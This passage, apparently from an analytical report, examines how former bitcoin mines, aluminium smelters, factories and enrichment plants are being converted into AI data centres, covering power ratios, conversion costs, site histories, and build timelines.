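That was about six months after the completion date on the state form. CoreWeave owns the chips and OpenAI probably uses them. Core Scientific also planned to fit out an eighth building starting in September 2026, which should add about 20 MW by mid-2027.

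Core Scientific's AI campus will need a third more grid capacity than the old mine to supply its computers with about the same amount of power. If the mine had used 297 MW with the 4% overhead that some miners report, about 286 MW would have reached its machines. With the eighth building, the AI campus will have 282 MW for its computers on a 394 MW connection.

The site had 262 MW of AI capacity running by mid-2026, although the Dallas Morning News reported in 2024 that improvements to its transmission equipment would come between 2027 and 2029. The city may have supplied some of the extra power before those improvements. Otherwise, Core Scientific must be running 262 MW of computers within the original 297 MW, which would leave only 35 MW for cooling, losses and reserve. That could be enough with efficient equipment, but there would be little to spare on a hot afternoon.

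### Why so much grid capacity never reaches the chips

In July 2026, Hut 8 had 949 MW of contracted IT capacity on 1,330 MW of utility capacity, a ratio of 0.71. Hut 8 does not publish how the other 381 MW is split between cooling, losses and reserve, but standard efficiency figures allow a rough estimate.

At the industry's average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.56, computers drawing 949 MW would need about 1,480 MW from the grid, more than Hut 8 has. At Google's PUE of 1.09, they would need only 1,034 MW, leaving almost 300 MW unused. Hut 8 is probably planning for a PUE between the two.

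A PUE of 1.2 would be reasonable for a new hall with liquid cooling. The campuses would then draw about 1,140 MW at full load. Roughly 190 MW of that would go to cooling, pumps, transformers and batteries. Another 190 MW would remain in reserve.

The reserve exists partly because of how engineers calculate PUE. Published figures are normally annual averages, but a grid connection has to carry the load on the hottest afternoon, when the cooling system works hardest. Operators also need spare capacity to recharge batteries after an outage. For much of the year, a site may therefore draw less power than it is entitled to.

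Other companies plan for similar ratios. Loadline's *Derate #001* (2026), an anonymous analysis of miners' power figures, cites 168 MW of IT capacity on up to 244 MW of utility capacity for Cipher's deal with Fluidstack at Barber Lake. The table compares Barber Lake with the other sites for which both figures are public.

| Site or company | Utility capacity (MW) | IT capacity (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
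| TeraWulf, Hawesville | 482 | About 370 | 0.77 |
| Hut 8, River Bend | 330 | 245 | 0.74 |
| Core Scientific, Denton with eighth building | 394 | 282 | 0.72 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point | 1,000 | 704 | 0.70 |
| Cipher, Barber Lake deal | Up to 244 | 168 | 0.69 |
| Core Scientific, all ten sites | 1,426 | 920 | 0.65 |

Core Scientific's total has the lowest ratio, perhaps because it includes mines the company had not yet redesigned, for which it would want a larger margin. An outsider who knows only a site's grid capacity can reasonably assume a ratio of about 0.7. With the 1,330 MW of Hut 8's two campuses, a mine with a PUE of 1.04 could run almost 1,280 MW of machines, about a third more than the AI tenants can.

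### The Beacon Point redesign

That default can still be badly wrong for a particular building. Hut 8 designed the first phase of Beacon Point for 224 MW of IT capacity, then redesigned the building around DSX, Nvidia's standard AI data centre layout, whose newer versions put more power in each rack. IT capacity rose 57% to 352 MW on what The Energy Mag describes as the same land and utility footprint. The expected value of the 15-year lease rose from $6.2 billion to $9.8 billion.

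Most of that gain probably came from using power that the original building would have left unused because it could not hold or cool enough equipment. The first phase has about 500 MW of utility capacity, and the original building would have given only 45% of it to computers. If the site had used all 500 MW, its PUE would have been 2.2, far worse than the industry average, so more efficient cooling cannot explain most of the gain. The redesign raised the computers' share to 70%, close to that of Hut 8's other campus.

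Riot made a similar change at Corsicana, raising the IT capacity of its standard building from 112 to 168 MW. The new version can run entirely on liquid cooling at more than 1,000 watts per square foot. Riot's managers said the change did not increase total construction spending, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW, Cuts Coinbase Loan Rate* (2026).

Grid capacity therefore sets a ceiling on a site's computing power but may be a poor guide to how much is installed. At 1.3 kW per chip, Beacon Point's first phase could have powered about 172,000 H100s in the original design and 271,000 in the new one. Even at Google's level of efficiency, its 500 MW could support at most about 460 MW of computers, or 350,000 H100s. Someone who knew only the size of the connection could not have told which of these figures was right.

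Floor area is an even weaker guide, because a building that looks the same from above can hold 50% more equipment. The type of chip also matters. Epoch AI believes Denton uses Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, and its estimate of 253,000 H100-equivalents on 262 MW works out to about 1.0 kW per H100-equivalent.

The landlord of an existing mine could add a good deal of computing power without asking the utility for more electricity, if the site has unused grid capacity and the building can take denser racks. New cooling equipment might be the only change visible from outside.

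### What a conversion costs

Published estimates of conversion costs per megawatt differ by a factor of about three. Bizouati-Kennedy reports that VanEck estimates $3-4 million for conversion, compared with $10-12 million for new construction. Other estimates for conversion reach $8-10 million. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the owner kept, who paid and which megawatts the estimate uses.

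The low figure closely matches Riot's first project for AMD. Riot expected to spend $89.8 million refitting an existing Rockdale building for 25 MW of IT capacity, or $3.6 million per megawatt, according to Blockspace. Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases* reports that the project finished on time and on budget in the second quarter of 2026.

But Riot already had the building, the grid connection, water and fibre, and AMD brings its own chips. Loadline warns against applying the figure to the rest of Rockdale, because later phases may need denser racks, different cooling or more backup. The warning seems right, since an owner would naturally convert the easiest building first.

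Costs rise quickly when less of the site is usable. Epoch AI cites a state filing that lists $110 million for the interior of Denton's eighth building, which already exists and should hold about 20 MW. That is $5.5 million per megawatt. Riot expects to spend about $6 million per megawatt on new buildings at Corsicana, where it already has power.

TeraWulf has budgeted $3.5-4.0 billion for the former smelter at Hawesville, or $9.5-10.8 million per megawatt of IT capacity. People often call such rebuilds conversions, so an estimate of $8-10 million per megawatt for "conversion" is plausible if it refers to a rebuild.

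| Project | Type | Cost counted | Per MW of IT capacity | Per MW of utility capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot, Rockdale, first AMD phase | Conversion | Refit of existing building | $3.6m | – |
| Core Scientific, Denton, eighth building | Conversion | Interior only | $5.5m | – |
| Riot, Corsicana | Rebuild | Construction | About $6m | – |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville | Rebuild | Buildings and permanent infrastructure | $9.5-10.8m | $7.3-8.3m |
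| Cipher, Barber Lake deal | New build | Estimated project cost | $9-11m | $6.2-7.6m |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, first phase | New build | Debt raised | $12.1m | $8.5m |
| Hut 8, River Bend | New build | Debt raised | $13.3m | $9.8m |

Estimates of cost per megawatt can differ by almost a third depending on whether they use IT capacity or utility capacity. Hut 8 borrowed $4.25 billion for the first phase of Beacon Point, which Converge Digest reports has 352 MW of IT capacity and about 500 MW of utility capacity. Based on that debt, the project costs $12.1 million per megawatt of IT capacity, or $8.5 million per megawatt of utility capacity. Hut 8's debt is probably a little higher than its construction costs. At River Bend, for instance, the company used the loan to recover $184 million that it had already invested.

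The tenant may also pay part of the conversion cost. When CoreWeave expanded its contract with Core Scientific in early 2025, Core Scientific agreed to contribute $104 million and CoreWeave took on the remaining costs, according to crypto.news. If all of that $104 million went into the roughly 70 MW that Core Scientific was adding at Denton, its share was $1.5 million per megawatt. An investor might reasonably use that figure to judge Core Scientific's return, but it is a poor estimate of what the buildings cost.

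Headline budgets can instead overstate the cost of a conversion. Core Scientific described its 2024 plan for Denton as a $6.1 billion investment in real property. For 282 MW, that is nearly $22 million per megawatt, about twice the normal cost of a new data centre. The total therefore probably includes some of the tenant's computers.

VanEck's range for new construction is easier to reconcile with Cipher's estimate and Hut 8's borrowing, which are both close to it. CryptoSlate's *Wall Street is paying up for Bitcoin miners' AI infrastructure* reports that VanEck used about $10 million per megawatt as its base and $12 million for later projects.

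Lease income also supports VanEck's distinction between cheap conversions and expensive new buildings. VanEck found that annual returns on construction cost, before financing, ranged from about 12% to 32%, with conversions near the top. Riot expects around $25 million a year from the first AMD phase, or 28% of what it spent. Hut 8 expects $655 million a year from the first phase of Beacon Point, or 15% of the debt it raised.

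Refitting a suitable building probably costs about $3.5-5.5 million per megawatt of IT capacity, and a rebuild $6-11 million. At that price, a rebuild can cost as much as a new site. Tenants may accept this because the chips cost far more than the building. At Hawesville, Anthropic will spend about $27 million per megawatt on computing equipment. Genoot told investors that an experienced data centre operator had said the real risk was delay, which could leave tens of billions of dollars of chips idle.

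## Why are old smelters, factories and enrichment plants being reused?

Aluminium smelters are among the few businesses that have ever used as much electricity as an AI campus. Many American smelters closed because they couldn't get cheap enough power, but AI companies can pay much more for it. A factory in Memphis, by contrast, had a usable building but very little power. The US government's former uranium enrichment plants have land and power lines but have lost much of their old electricity supply.

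| Site | Former use | Power for the new use | Reused besides land, lines and substation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Smelter until 2022 | About 480 MW | Fibre |
| Massena East, New York | Smelter until 2014, then bitcoin mine | 435 MW, with 200 MW more requested | Part of the plant, for mining |
| Rockdale, Texas | Smelter until 2008, then bitcoin mine | 700 MW | Mine buildings, fibre and water supply |
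| Memphis, Tennessee | Electrolux appliance factory | 150 MW from the grid, after upgrades | Factory building |
| Greenidge, New York | Coal-fired power station, then gas-fired with a bitcoin mine | 200 MW requested, besides its own generation | Generating plant |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Enrichment plant until 2013 | – | Little or nothing |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Enrichment plant until 2001 | Up to 10,000 MW planned | Little or nothing |
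| Hamina, Finland | Paper mill until 2008 | – | Seawater tunnel and some buildings |

### Why a smelter needs so much power

Smelters make aluminium from alumina, a white powder refined from ore. They dissolve the alumina in molten salt at about 960°C and pass an electric current through it, which separates the metal from the oxygen. Each steel cell, or pot, runs at only four or five volts but takes hundreds of thousands of amps. Engineers wire a hundred or more pots in a row, called a potline, so that the same current flows through all of them.

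Chemistry sets a minimum for the electricity a smelter uses. Every aluminium atom needs three electrons, or about 2,980 amp-hours per kilogram of metal. At 4.5 volts, that is 13,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per tonne, and wasted current and other equipment add more. The Aluminum Association and Wittsend Commodity Advisors' *Powering up American Aluminum* (2025), an industry paper, gives a total of 14,821 kWh per tonne. A modern smelter that makes 750,000 tonnes a year would therefore draw an average of about 1,270 megawatts. Older American plants are smaller but still need hundreds of megawatts.

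The current also has to keep flowing. It heats the bath as well as separating the metal, so if it stops for more than a few hours, the contents of the pots start to freeze. CleanTechnica (2025) notes that interruptions damage the equipment. To restart an idle plant, workers have to reline the pots with new brick, replace the carbon blocks at the bottom and then power up one or two pots a day. At that pace, a line of 100 pots takes 50 to 100 days to start, not counting the relining.

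Utilities welcomed smelters because their demand for power hardly varied between day and night, and built lines and substations to suit them. This equipment can last for decades and is not specific to aluminium production. A smelter usually closes because of the price of power or metal, which leaves the lines in working order.

Big Rivers, the power cooperative that serves Hawesville, also has a reason to look for a new customer. It has lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the smelter stopped, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*.

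A data centre doesn't need a smelter's pots, or the rectifiers that convert the grid's alternating current into direct current for them. Suppliers told one aluminium producer that new rectifiers would take more than five years to arrive, so once a buyer scraps the old ones, the plant is much less likely to make metal again.

### What each side can pay for electricity

A company building a new American smelter needs an electricity contract for at least 20 years at $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) or less, according to the industry paper. A company restarting an idle smelter needs the same price for ten years.

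The usual comparison is with $115 per MWh for a data centre. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, credits both figures to an estimate by SAFE, a US energy policy group. The Aluminum Association's *Aluminum is Critical to America* (2025) gives the data centre figure as "up to $115/MWh".

The higher number appears to come from a single deal, in which Microsoft agreed to buy power from a nuclear reactor that Constellation Energy is reopening at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Outside analysis suggested that Microsoft accepted a price of up to $115. It was paying for carbon-free power from a plant that had to be restored first, so the price is a poor guide to what data centres normally pay. It also isn't necessarily the most they could pay.

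Still, AI companies clearly can outbid smelters for electricity, and Hawesville gives a rough idea of how much more they can pay. A site drawing 480 MW all year uses about 4.2 million MWh, so paying $115 per MWh instead of $40 would cost an extra $315 million a year. Anthropic's rent there averages $950 million a year. If its $10 billion of computing equipment lasts five years, the equipment costs another $2 billion a year. With electricity at $40, the total comes to about $3.1 billion a year, and paying $115 would raise it by about a tenth.

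For a smelter, the same increase would add about $1,100 to the cost of each tonne of metal. SAFE's *Grid Power, Industrial Might* estimates that electricity makes up 40% of aluminium production costs. If electricity made up that share at $40 per MWh, a price of $115 would raise a smelter's total costs by 75%.

American smelters were in trouble well before AI companies wanted their power. Industrial customers in Kentucky paid an average of $65.50 per MWh in 2023, while Canadian smelters paid between $26.50 and $41. That gap alone made a Kentucky smelter's costs roughly $360-580 per tonne higher than a Canadian smelter's.

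Smelter owners have found before that their electricity was worth more than their metal. In 2000 and 2001, wholesale electricity prices in the Pacific Northwest rose to ten times their historical average. Smelters there shut down and sold their power back to the market.

### Hawesville

Century Aluminum suspended production at Hawesville in 2022, when energy prices rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The company expected to restart within a year, according to the column *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*, but power never became cheap enough. Century had failed to get an affordable long-term contract and had been buying electricity on the daily market.

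By 2025, restarting the smelter would have required more than cheap power. The industry paper reported that one of the five potlines might need to be completely refurbished, that the plant making carbon parts needed repairs, and that the workforce had moved to other employers.

TeraWulf bought the site in February 2026. ForkLog gives the price as $200 million plus a 6.8% stake for Century. The cash comes to about $420,000 per megawatt of grid capacity, or roughly a twentieth of what TeraWulf expects to spend on buildings and infrastructure. A much higher price for the land and its grid connection would therefore have added very little to the project's total cost.

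On 6 July, TeraWulf announced that Anthropic would lease the data centre for 20 years for a total of $19 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the first capacity should start in the second half of 2027 and all 401 MW should be running in 2028. The campus also reuses fibre already on the site.

Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* also gives the IT load as 401 MW, higher than the other published figure of about 370 MW. A 401 MW load would leave only 79 MW for cooling, losses and reserve, a small margin compared with other sites.

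The smelter reportedly drew about 480 MW continuously, so the AI campus could bring the site's electricity use back to roughly its old level. The campus will also run day and night, but its contract allows the power supply to be interrupted, which would not have suited a smelter.

### Massena East

In Massena, in the far north of New York, an aluminium smelter site became a bitcoin mine, and there are now plans to turn it into an AI data centre. Alcoa, the largest US aluminium producer, began smelting in the town in 1903 because dams on the St Lawrence River supplied cheap power. In 2014 it closed its East plant, which could produce 84,000 tonnes a year.

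Alcoa's smelter in Massena, New York, closed despite having cheap electricity. Alcoa had a long-term contract with the state-owned New York Power Authority and planned to invest there, but it cancelled the project after aluminium prices fell by 37% in the financial crisis and by another third between 2012 and 2015.

Mining began in part of the plant in 2018. index.vn reports that the miner Coinmint took a ten-year lease, and that NYDIG, a New York bitcoin company, invested in Coinmint in October 2024 and installed its own machines. NYDIG now wants to turn the site into a data centre using up to 635 MW. The existing equipment can supply 435 MW, and the company has applied for the other 200 MW.

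That 435 MW is far more than the smelter needed when it closed. At the industry paper's rate, producing 84,000 tonnes a year would take an average of about 142 MW. Older pots may have used more than that, but hardly three times as much. The plant had been larger in earlier decades, but the site probably did not always draw 435 MW.

In April 2026, Alcoa's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was close to a deal with NYDIG (*Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site*, 2026). In October, Alcoa agreed to sell parts of Massena East for data centre development for up to $315 million (Moadel, *Alcoa Gains 8%, United States Antimony Jumps 10% After Alcoa's Q3 Beat*, 2026). Alcoa did not name the buyer, but NYDIG is the obvious candidate, given the talks and its presence on the site.

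The project may still have to wait, because the state paused permits for large data centres in July. In September, the town board voted 3-2 to clear the way for a data centre of 1.5 million square feet, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). But Marcellus Drilling News, a trade publication hostile to the pause, argues in *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026) that the pause has frozen the Massena plan. A working grid connection may save time with the utility, but a developer still needs other permits.

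Alcoa still runs another smelter in Massena, where it has announced a ten-year contract for 240 MW of hydropower, starting in April 2026, and an investment of about $60 million (Alcoa, 2025). Smelting can evidently continue in the town when a public supplier offers a long contract at a price Alcoa can accept.

Massena East was one of ten closed American sites that Alcoa put up for sale. Aluminum Market Update reports that the company hoped to raise between $500 million and $1 billion from them over five years. Alcoa preferred joint ventures and payments over several years to simple land sales, presumably because it wanted a share of any later income from the power connections. Massena East alone could bring in between a third and two thirds of the target.

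### Rockdale

Rockdale went through the same three uses earlier and is further along. Alcoa opened a smelter there in the 1950s, stopped production in 2008 and made the closure permanent in 2017. The neighbouring power station, which burned local coal, closed in early 2018. Transmission lines still connected the site to the Texas grid, so a new user could buy power from elsewhere.

The mining company Whinstone built on land it leased at Rockdale, and Riot bought Whinstone in 2021. That year, Alcoa sold its Rockdale property, more than 30,000 acres, for $240 million. Alcoa may get $315 million for part of Massena East, which covers only about 1,300 acres. The properties differ in many ways, but acreage clearly doesn't determine the price.

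Riot was a tenant at Rockdale until January 2026, when it bought the 200 acres under its mine for $96 million. At the same time, it announced its first AI lease there, with AMD. Owning the land probably makes it easier to sign a 20-year lease and borrow against it, since neither the tenant nor the lender has to worry about a separate landowner.

AMD and Riot's other AI tenant have now leased 241 MW there. At the usual ratio of IT to grid capacity, they would need about 340 MW from the grid, half of the site's connection. Riot could keep mining with the rest or lease it later.

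AMD's first hall at Rockdale uses a former cryptocurrency-mining building and none of the smelter's buildings. The project therefore counts as a conversion of the mine but a rebuild of the smelter site.

### A factory in Memphis

In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI chose a former Electrolux cooking-appliance factory in Memphis for its first large data centre. The building had about 785,000 square feet under one roof and a floor made for industrial equipment, and xAI had its first 100,000 chips running there within months.

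The factory had only about 8 MW of power available when the project began, roughly a twentieth of what 100,000 H100s need. The utility raised the supply to 50 MW, and a new substation later brought it to 150 MW. In the meantime, xAI ran gas turbines on the site and used large batteries to smooth sudden changes in demand. Residents and environmental groups objected to pollution from the turbines.

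In Memphis, xAI reused an oven factory's building but had to find the electricity, whereas developers at most smelters reuse the power connection and need a new building. An ordinary factory may have good roads, water and a strong floor, but assembling ovens takes much less power than smelting metal. A developer looking for a large grid connection would do better with a steelworks or chemical plant.

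A factory's cooling system can also be reused. Google bought a closed paper mill at Hamina, on the Finnish coast, in 2009 and now cools its data centre with seawater brought in through the mill's old tunnel. AI halls need to get rid of even more heat than Hamina, which Google didn't build for AI, so old cooling water systems could be valuable where the permits still apply.

### A power station in New York

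Greenidge, on Seneca Lake in New York, began as a coal-fired power station. It closed in 2011, reopened on natural gas in 2017 and later began powering a bitcoin mine on the same site. Misdary (2026) reports in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* that the mine has more than 20,000 machines and that its owner, now called Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, wants to turn it into a data centre.

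In this case the owner would also reuse the generating plant. But Vulcan has asked for another 200 MW from the grid. A power station's lines can carry electricity in either direction, but permission to send power out does not include permission to draw the same amount. The grid operator has to check whether other power stations and lines can serve the new load, especially on days of high demand.

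State officials would not tell Misdary whether the pause on data centre permits covered Vulcan's plan. They said they had received no new application for the change from mining to data centre operations.

### Uranium enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth

The US government's old enrichment plants used even more electricity than smelters. They raised the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and weapons need by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with that isotope are lighter but move only about 0.4% faster, so the plants repeated the step more than a thousand times, using electric compressors to drive the gas through each stage. Paducah, in Kentucky, and Portsmouth, in Ohio, could each draw roughly 2,000 MW or more. Centrifuges do the same work with a few per cent of the power, which left the old plants uneconomic. Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium in 2001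 and Paducah in 2013.

In July 2025, the Department of Energy named Paducah as one of four federal sites where it wanted private developers to build AI data centres and new power plants. An AI developer would get land and access to transmission lines, but would be unlikely to want the old process buildings, which are contaminated with radioactive material and chemicals. The start-up General Matter leases another part of the site and plans to resume uranium enrichment there.

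SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, plans a much larger development at Portsmouth, with up to 10,000 MW of data centres and about 9,200 MW of new gas-fired generation. At full size, the data centres would need around five times the power that the enrichment plant used, so the old connection could supply only the early stages at best.

Even Portsmouth's original power supply is no longer available to a new user. A group of utilities built two coal-fired power stations in the 1950s to serve the site. Both still run, but the government gave up its contract in 2003 and the electricity now goes to the utilities' other customers. In the terms used for mines, the Portsmouth plan is close to a new build on old government land.

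### The dispute over aluminium and jobs

The aluminium industry says that AI is taking power the United States needs to make metal. The country had 33 smelters in 1980 and now has four in operation, according to Canary Media (2026). It imports more than four million tonnes of newly smelted aluminium a year, and uses the metal in aircraft, armour and power lines. S&P Global quotes Joe Quinn of SAFE as saying that AI and manufacturing are competing but that the country needs both.

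The industry's best example is the Hawesville smelter, which could produce about 250,000 tonnes a year. That is roughly two fifths of the idle American capacity that the industry paper listed for possible restart in 2025. Now that TeraWulf has the site, restarting the smelter is no longer an option.

Supporters of the sales can point out that the smelters had already closed. When cryptocurrency miners began signing AI leases, Rockdale had been idle for 16 years and Massena East for ten. According to the industry's own paper, the most important cause of the decline was the deregulation of electricity, followed by competition from Russia and China. Century is also still trying to expand in the United States. In the week it announced the Hawesville sale, it named contractors for a new smelter in Oklahoma, which it plans to build with Emirates Global Aluminium, according to Recycling Today.

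It is unclear whether anyone would have restarted the Hawesville smelter without the AI boom. Century had been unable to restart it for more than three years, even with tariffs on imported metal. At Kentucky's average industrial price in 2023, the power to make 250,000 tonnes of aluminium a year would have cost about $95 million more than at $40 per MWh. A government that badly wanted the metal could have paid the difference, but it would also have had to help with repairs and recruitment. Higher tariffs have since raised American aluminium prices, so a smelter might now be able to afford somewhat more expensive power.

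The industry's case is stronger for future smelters than for closed ones. The Oklahoma project still had no power contract in April 2026, and AI companies are bidding for the same electricity. Leaving Massena East or Rockdale empty would not solve that problem, but a long-term contract for cheap public power might, as it has at Alcoa's surviving Massena plant. Recycling can also help, since it uses about 95% less energy than making new metal. It already supplies around 80% of American production, though recycled aluminium doesn't suit every use.

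Jobs are a separate argument for reuse, because towns want a new employer. Hawesville lost more than 600 jobs when the smelter stopped. Building the AI campus will bring work for a while, but data centres usually need far fewer people once they are running. Skibell (2026) reports in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that the project has still drawn local opposition.

Massena is just as divided. North Country Now's *Massena town board split on future of data centers in North Country* reports that the board rejected a six-month ban on data centres. In November, the Akwesasne Mohawk, whose territory is nearby, called for a moratorium at a meeting that ended with police on standby, according to North Country Now's *Packed house at Massena Town Board*. Another public meeting, reported in early December, was calmer, and North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate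 support* describes some support for the project.

Limits on data centres would not necessarily bring smelting jobs back to these towns. Unless someone also offers cheap power for a decade or more, an old smelter would probably become another bitcoin mine or stand empty.

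## How much time does an existing site save?

A site with a working grid connection can save several years if the alternative is to wait for a new one. It saves much less, perhaps only months, if the alternative is a new site that generates its own power at first. Miners have refitted halls and had the first AI capacity running within three to six months. Most of the larger rebuilds will take 10 to 22 months, about as long as new campuses whose owners have already arranged the power.

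### Which steps an existing site skips

A large US project typically takes about 24 months from approval to the first running chips, according to estimates in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The study, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 34 for the United Kingdom and 42 for Germany. These figures exclude the time spent finding land and getting planning permission, which companies seldom disclose. They also average projects that wait for the grid with those that burn gas on site until their grid connection is ready.

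The table splits the work into steps, with times from 2025 and 2026.

| Step | Time at a new site | At an existing site |
|---|---|---|
| Land and local permits | Rarely public | Sometimes shorter |
| Grid study | 1-2 years | Often skipped if the load and connection stay the same |
| Lines and substation | 3-7 years in busy markets, including the wait for a connection | Mostly skipped |
| Transformers and switchgear | 12-18 months or more | Main transformers kept, most other equipment still ordered |
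| Building | About 6 months from first steel to first hall on a fast schedule | Shorter for a conversion, unchanged for a rebuild |
| Chips | About 6 months to get 100,000 running | Unchanged |

The grid figures come from Sean Farrell, an executive at TeraWulf, in Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*. His company sells sites with existing grid connections, so he has a reason to stress how long getting a new one takes. The equipment times come from Core Scientific. The building time comes from TeraWulf's schedule for one hall at Lake Mariner, its campus at a former coal plant in western New York, where crews worked around the clock. The chip figure comes from Stargate Abilene, which received its first chips in June 2025 and had about 100,000 running by December.

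These steps can overlap, because a developer can order transformers and put up the hall while the utility works on the connection. The slowest step therefore largely determines when the data centre is ready. At a new site in a busy market, that is the grid connection, which takes three to seven years. At an existing site, it is probably the electrical equipment, which takes 12 to 18 months. An existing site would then save between one and a half and six years, which fits the industry's claim.

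But a developer can also bring its own generators, as Stargate Abilene did. It energised its first 147 MW in 13 months, so using an old mine or smelter could hardly have saved it years.

Even a short delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $440 million. At the same rate, a year's delay at a 400 MW campus such as Hawesville would cost around $2.2 billion, eleven times the $200 million in cash that TeraWulf paid for the smelter. A three-month delay there would cost about $700 million.

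A high price for an existing connection could therefore make sense even if the wait for a new one is shorter than seven years. The estimate assumes that AI chips will continue to rent for high prices. It also treats the building and the chips as one business, but at Hawesville TeraWulf and Anthropic would share the gain.

### How long real projects took

The next table shows the time from a lease, purchase or approval to the first AI capacity. Only the first four projects have reached that point. The times for the rest come from company schedules.

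| Project | Start | Power at the start | First AI capacity | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis (converted factory) | 2024, work begins | 8 MW, later 150 MW | 2024 | 4 |
| Riot, Rockdale, for AMD (converted mine) | January 2026, lease | On | Q2 2026, 25 MW | 3-5 |
| Core Scientific, Denton (converted mine) | November 2024, city approval | On | May 2025, 8 MW | 6 |
| Stargate Abilene (new build) | Start of project | None | 147 MW | 13 |
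| Bitdeer, Tydal (probably a conversion) | August 2026, lease | On | End of 2026 | About 4 |
| Hut 8, unnamed mine (conversion or rebuild) | December 2026, lease | On | Q2 2027 | 4-7 |
| Core Scientific, five sites for AMD (conversion or rebuild) | July 2026, leases | On, at least in part | First half of 2027 | 5-11 |
| Riot, Corsicana (rebuild) | November 2026, lease | On | September 2027, 400 MW | 10 |
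| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, fourth building (rebuild) | August 2025, lease | On | July 2026 | 11 |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville (rebuild) | July 2026, lease | On | Q4 2027 | 15-17 |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville (rebuild) | February 2026, purchase | Substation live, new supply contract needed | Second half of 2027 | 17-22 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point (new build) | May 2026, lease | Planned before the lease | Q3 2027 | 14-17 |

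Several of the lease and delivery dates come from Bizouati-Kennedy. Hut 8 (2026) announced the first Beacon Point lease on 6 May. xAI says its Memphis site took 122 days.

The conversions look fastest partly because their first phases are small. Denton, the best-documented conversion, had 8 MW running after six months but took about 16 months, including some delay for bad weather, to reach 131 MW. Abilene, a new build on empty land, had 147 MW energised in 13 months, so the conversion was slower to reach a scale of 100 MW or more.

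Beacon Point can also be compared with the rebuilds. Hut 8 expects to deliver its first capacity there 14 to 17 months after signing the lease. The equivalent period is 12 to 18 months for Hawesville, where TeraWulf signed Anthropic as a tenant in July 2026, and 15 to 17 months for Sandersville. The old sites show no clear advantage after the lease, because Hut 8 had planned the power for Beacon Point before it had an AI tenant. Any time that a smelter or mine saves comes before the lease, while other developers are still looking for power, and lease announcements rarely cover that period.

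TeraWulf's own sites allow a rough comparison. The company bought the Muskie site in eastern Kentucky later in 2026 than it bought Hawesville, and expects the first 500 MW of power there in the third quarter of 2028. That is about a year after the first capacity at Hawesville, though the two sites may differ in other ways. At Lake Mariner, existing power let TeraWulf schedule a hall within a year of the lease, but co-founder Nazar Khan told the Blockspace Podcast in July that a further 250 MW should arrive around 2029, a wait of about three years.

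In Memphis, xAI instead saved time because it could start installing computers in the factory almost at once, and temporary gas turbines and batteries made up for the site's small grid connection. A developer with an empty warehouse and the same turbines might have saved as much time.

A dozen projects can show what is possible but not what is typical, because companies lease their readiest sites first and advertise the ones that go well. A mine that no tenant wants never gets a delivery date. Eight of the twelve entries are still promises, and Khan said he would bet that developers will build fewer data centres than they have announced. He said the market can't tell whether the shortfall will be 5% or 95%. A fairer test would compare existing and new sites of the same size in the same region, measuring time from the day each developer started looking for land.

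### Why a mine's megawatts are not always usable

Some miners got large connections because they agreed to switch off when the grid was short of power. If a utility can cut off a 300 MW mine on the hottest afternoons, it doesn't have to build lines and power stations to serve the mine at those times. If an AI tenant wants firm supply, the utility may have to build them, and the site would then lose much of the time it would have saved.

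AI companies and bitcoin miners want such different power contracts because an hour without power costs an AI company far more. On the Carnegie study's figures, a new 100 MW AI data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $270,000 an hour. A 100 MW mine with machines like the ones Hut 8 is removing would earn about $9,300 an hour with bitcoin at $60,000. A grid operator would have to pay the AI company about thirty times as much as the miner to switch off.

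Landlords with interruptible supply can buy firm power if the utility has it, install generators and batteries, or lease only the share of the connection that the utility will guarantee and keep mining with the rest. Hawesville's supply is interruptible, so TeraWulf or Anthropic will need another source of power for the hours when the utility cuts it.

New sites in Texas no longer get fully firm supply either. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 state law on cutting power to large loads in a grid emergency, covers sites that connect from 1 January 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog. Blockspace's *ERCOT confronts AI boom with grid overhaul in 2026* describes a mandatory programme that lets utilities remotely disconnect loads of 75 MW or more during emergencies. Mines connected before 2026 could have an advantage if regulators treat a converted mine as the same load.

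Texas regulators also required an AI data centre beside a wind farm to cut its consumption in emergencies, Utility Dive reports. Commissioners reasoned that if one load on the site stayed on while another switched off, the wind farm's output would not reach the grid when it was most needed.

Contracts with investors or other miners may also restrict how a mine can use its power. In December, the mining company Soluna agreed to pay the investment firm Spring Lane Capital $10 million for the right to move power from two Texas mines to AI buildings without Spring Lane's consent. Spring Lane will also get stakes of 8% to 9.5% in the new projects, according to Basis Desk. Hut 8 had a similar problem but can resolve it faster, because its agreement with American Bitcoin lets it clear a hosting site within 45 days of giving notice, a small part of any construction schedule.

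### Does a switch from mining to AI need a new grid study?

In Texas, a switch at an existing mine generally doesn't need a new grid study if the site's maximum demand and connection point stay the same. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid and studies each site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more before it connects. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) also lists two changes that send an existing site back for study:

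- The owner raises the site's peak demand by 75 MW or more.
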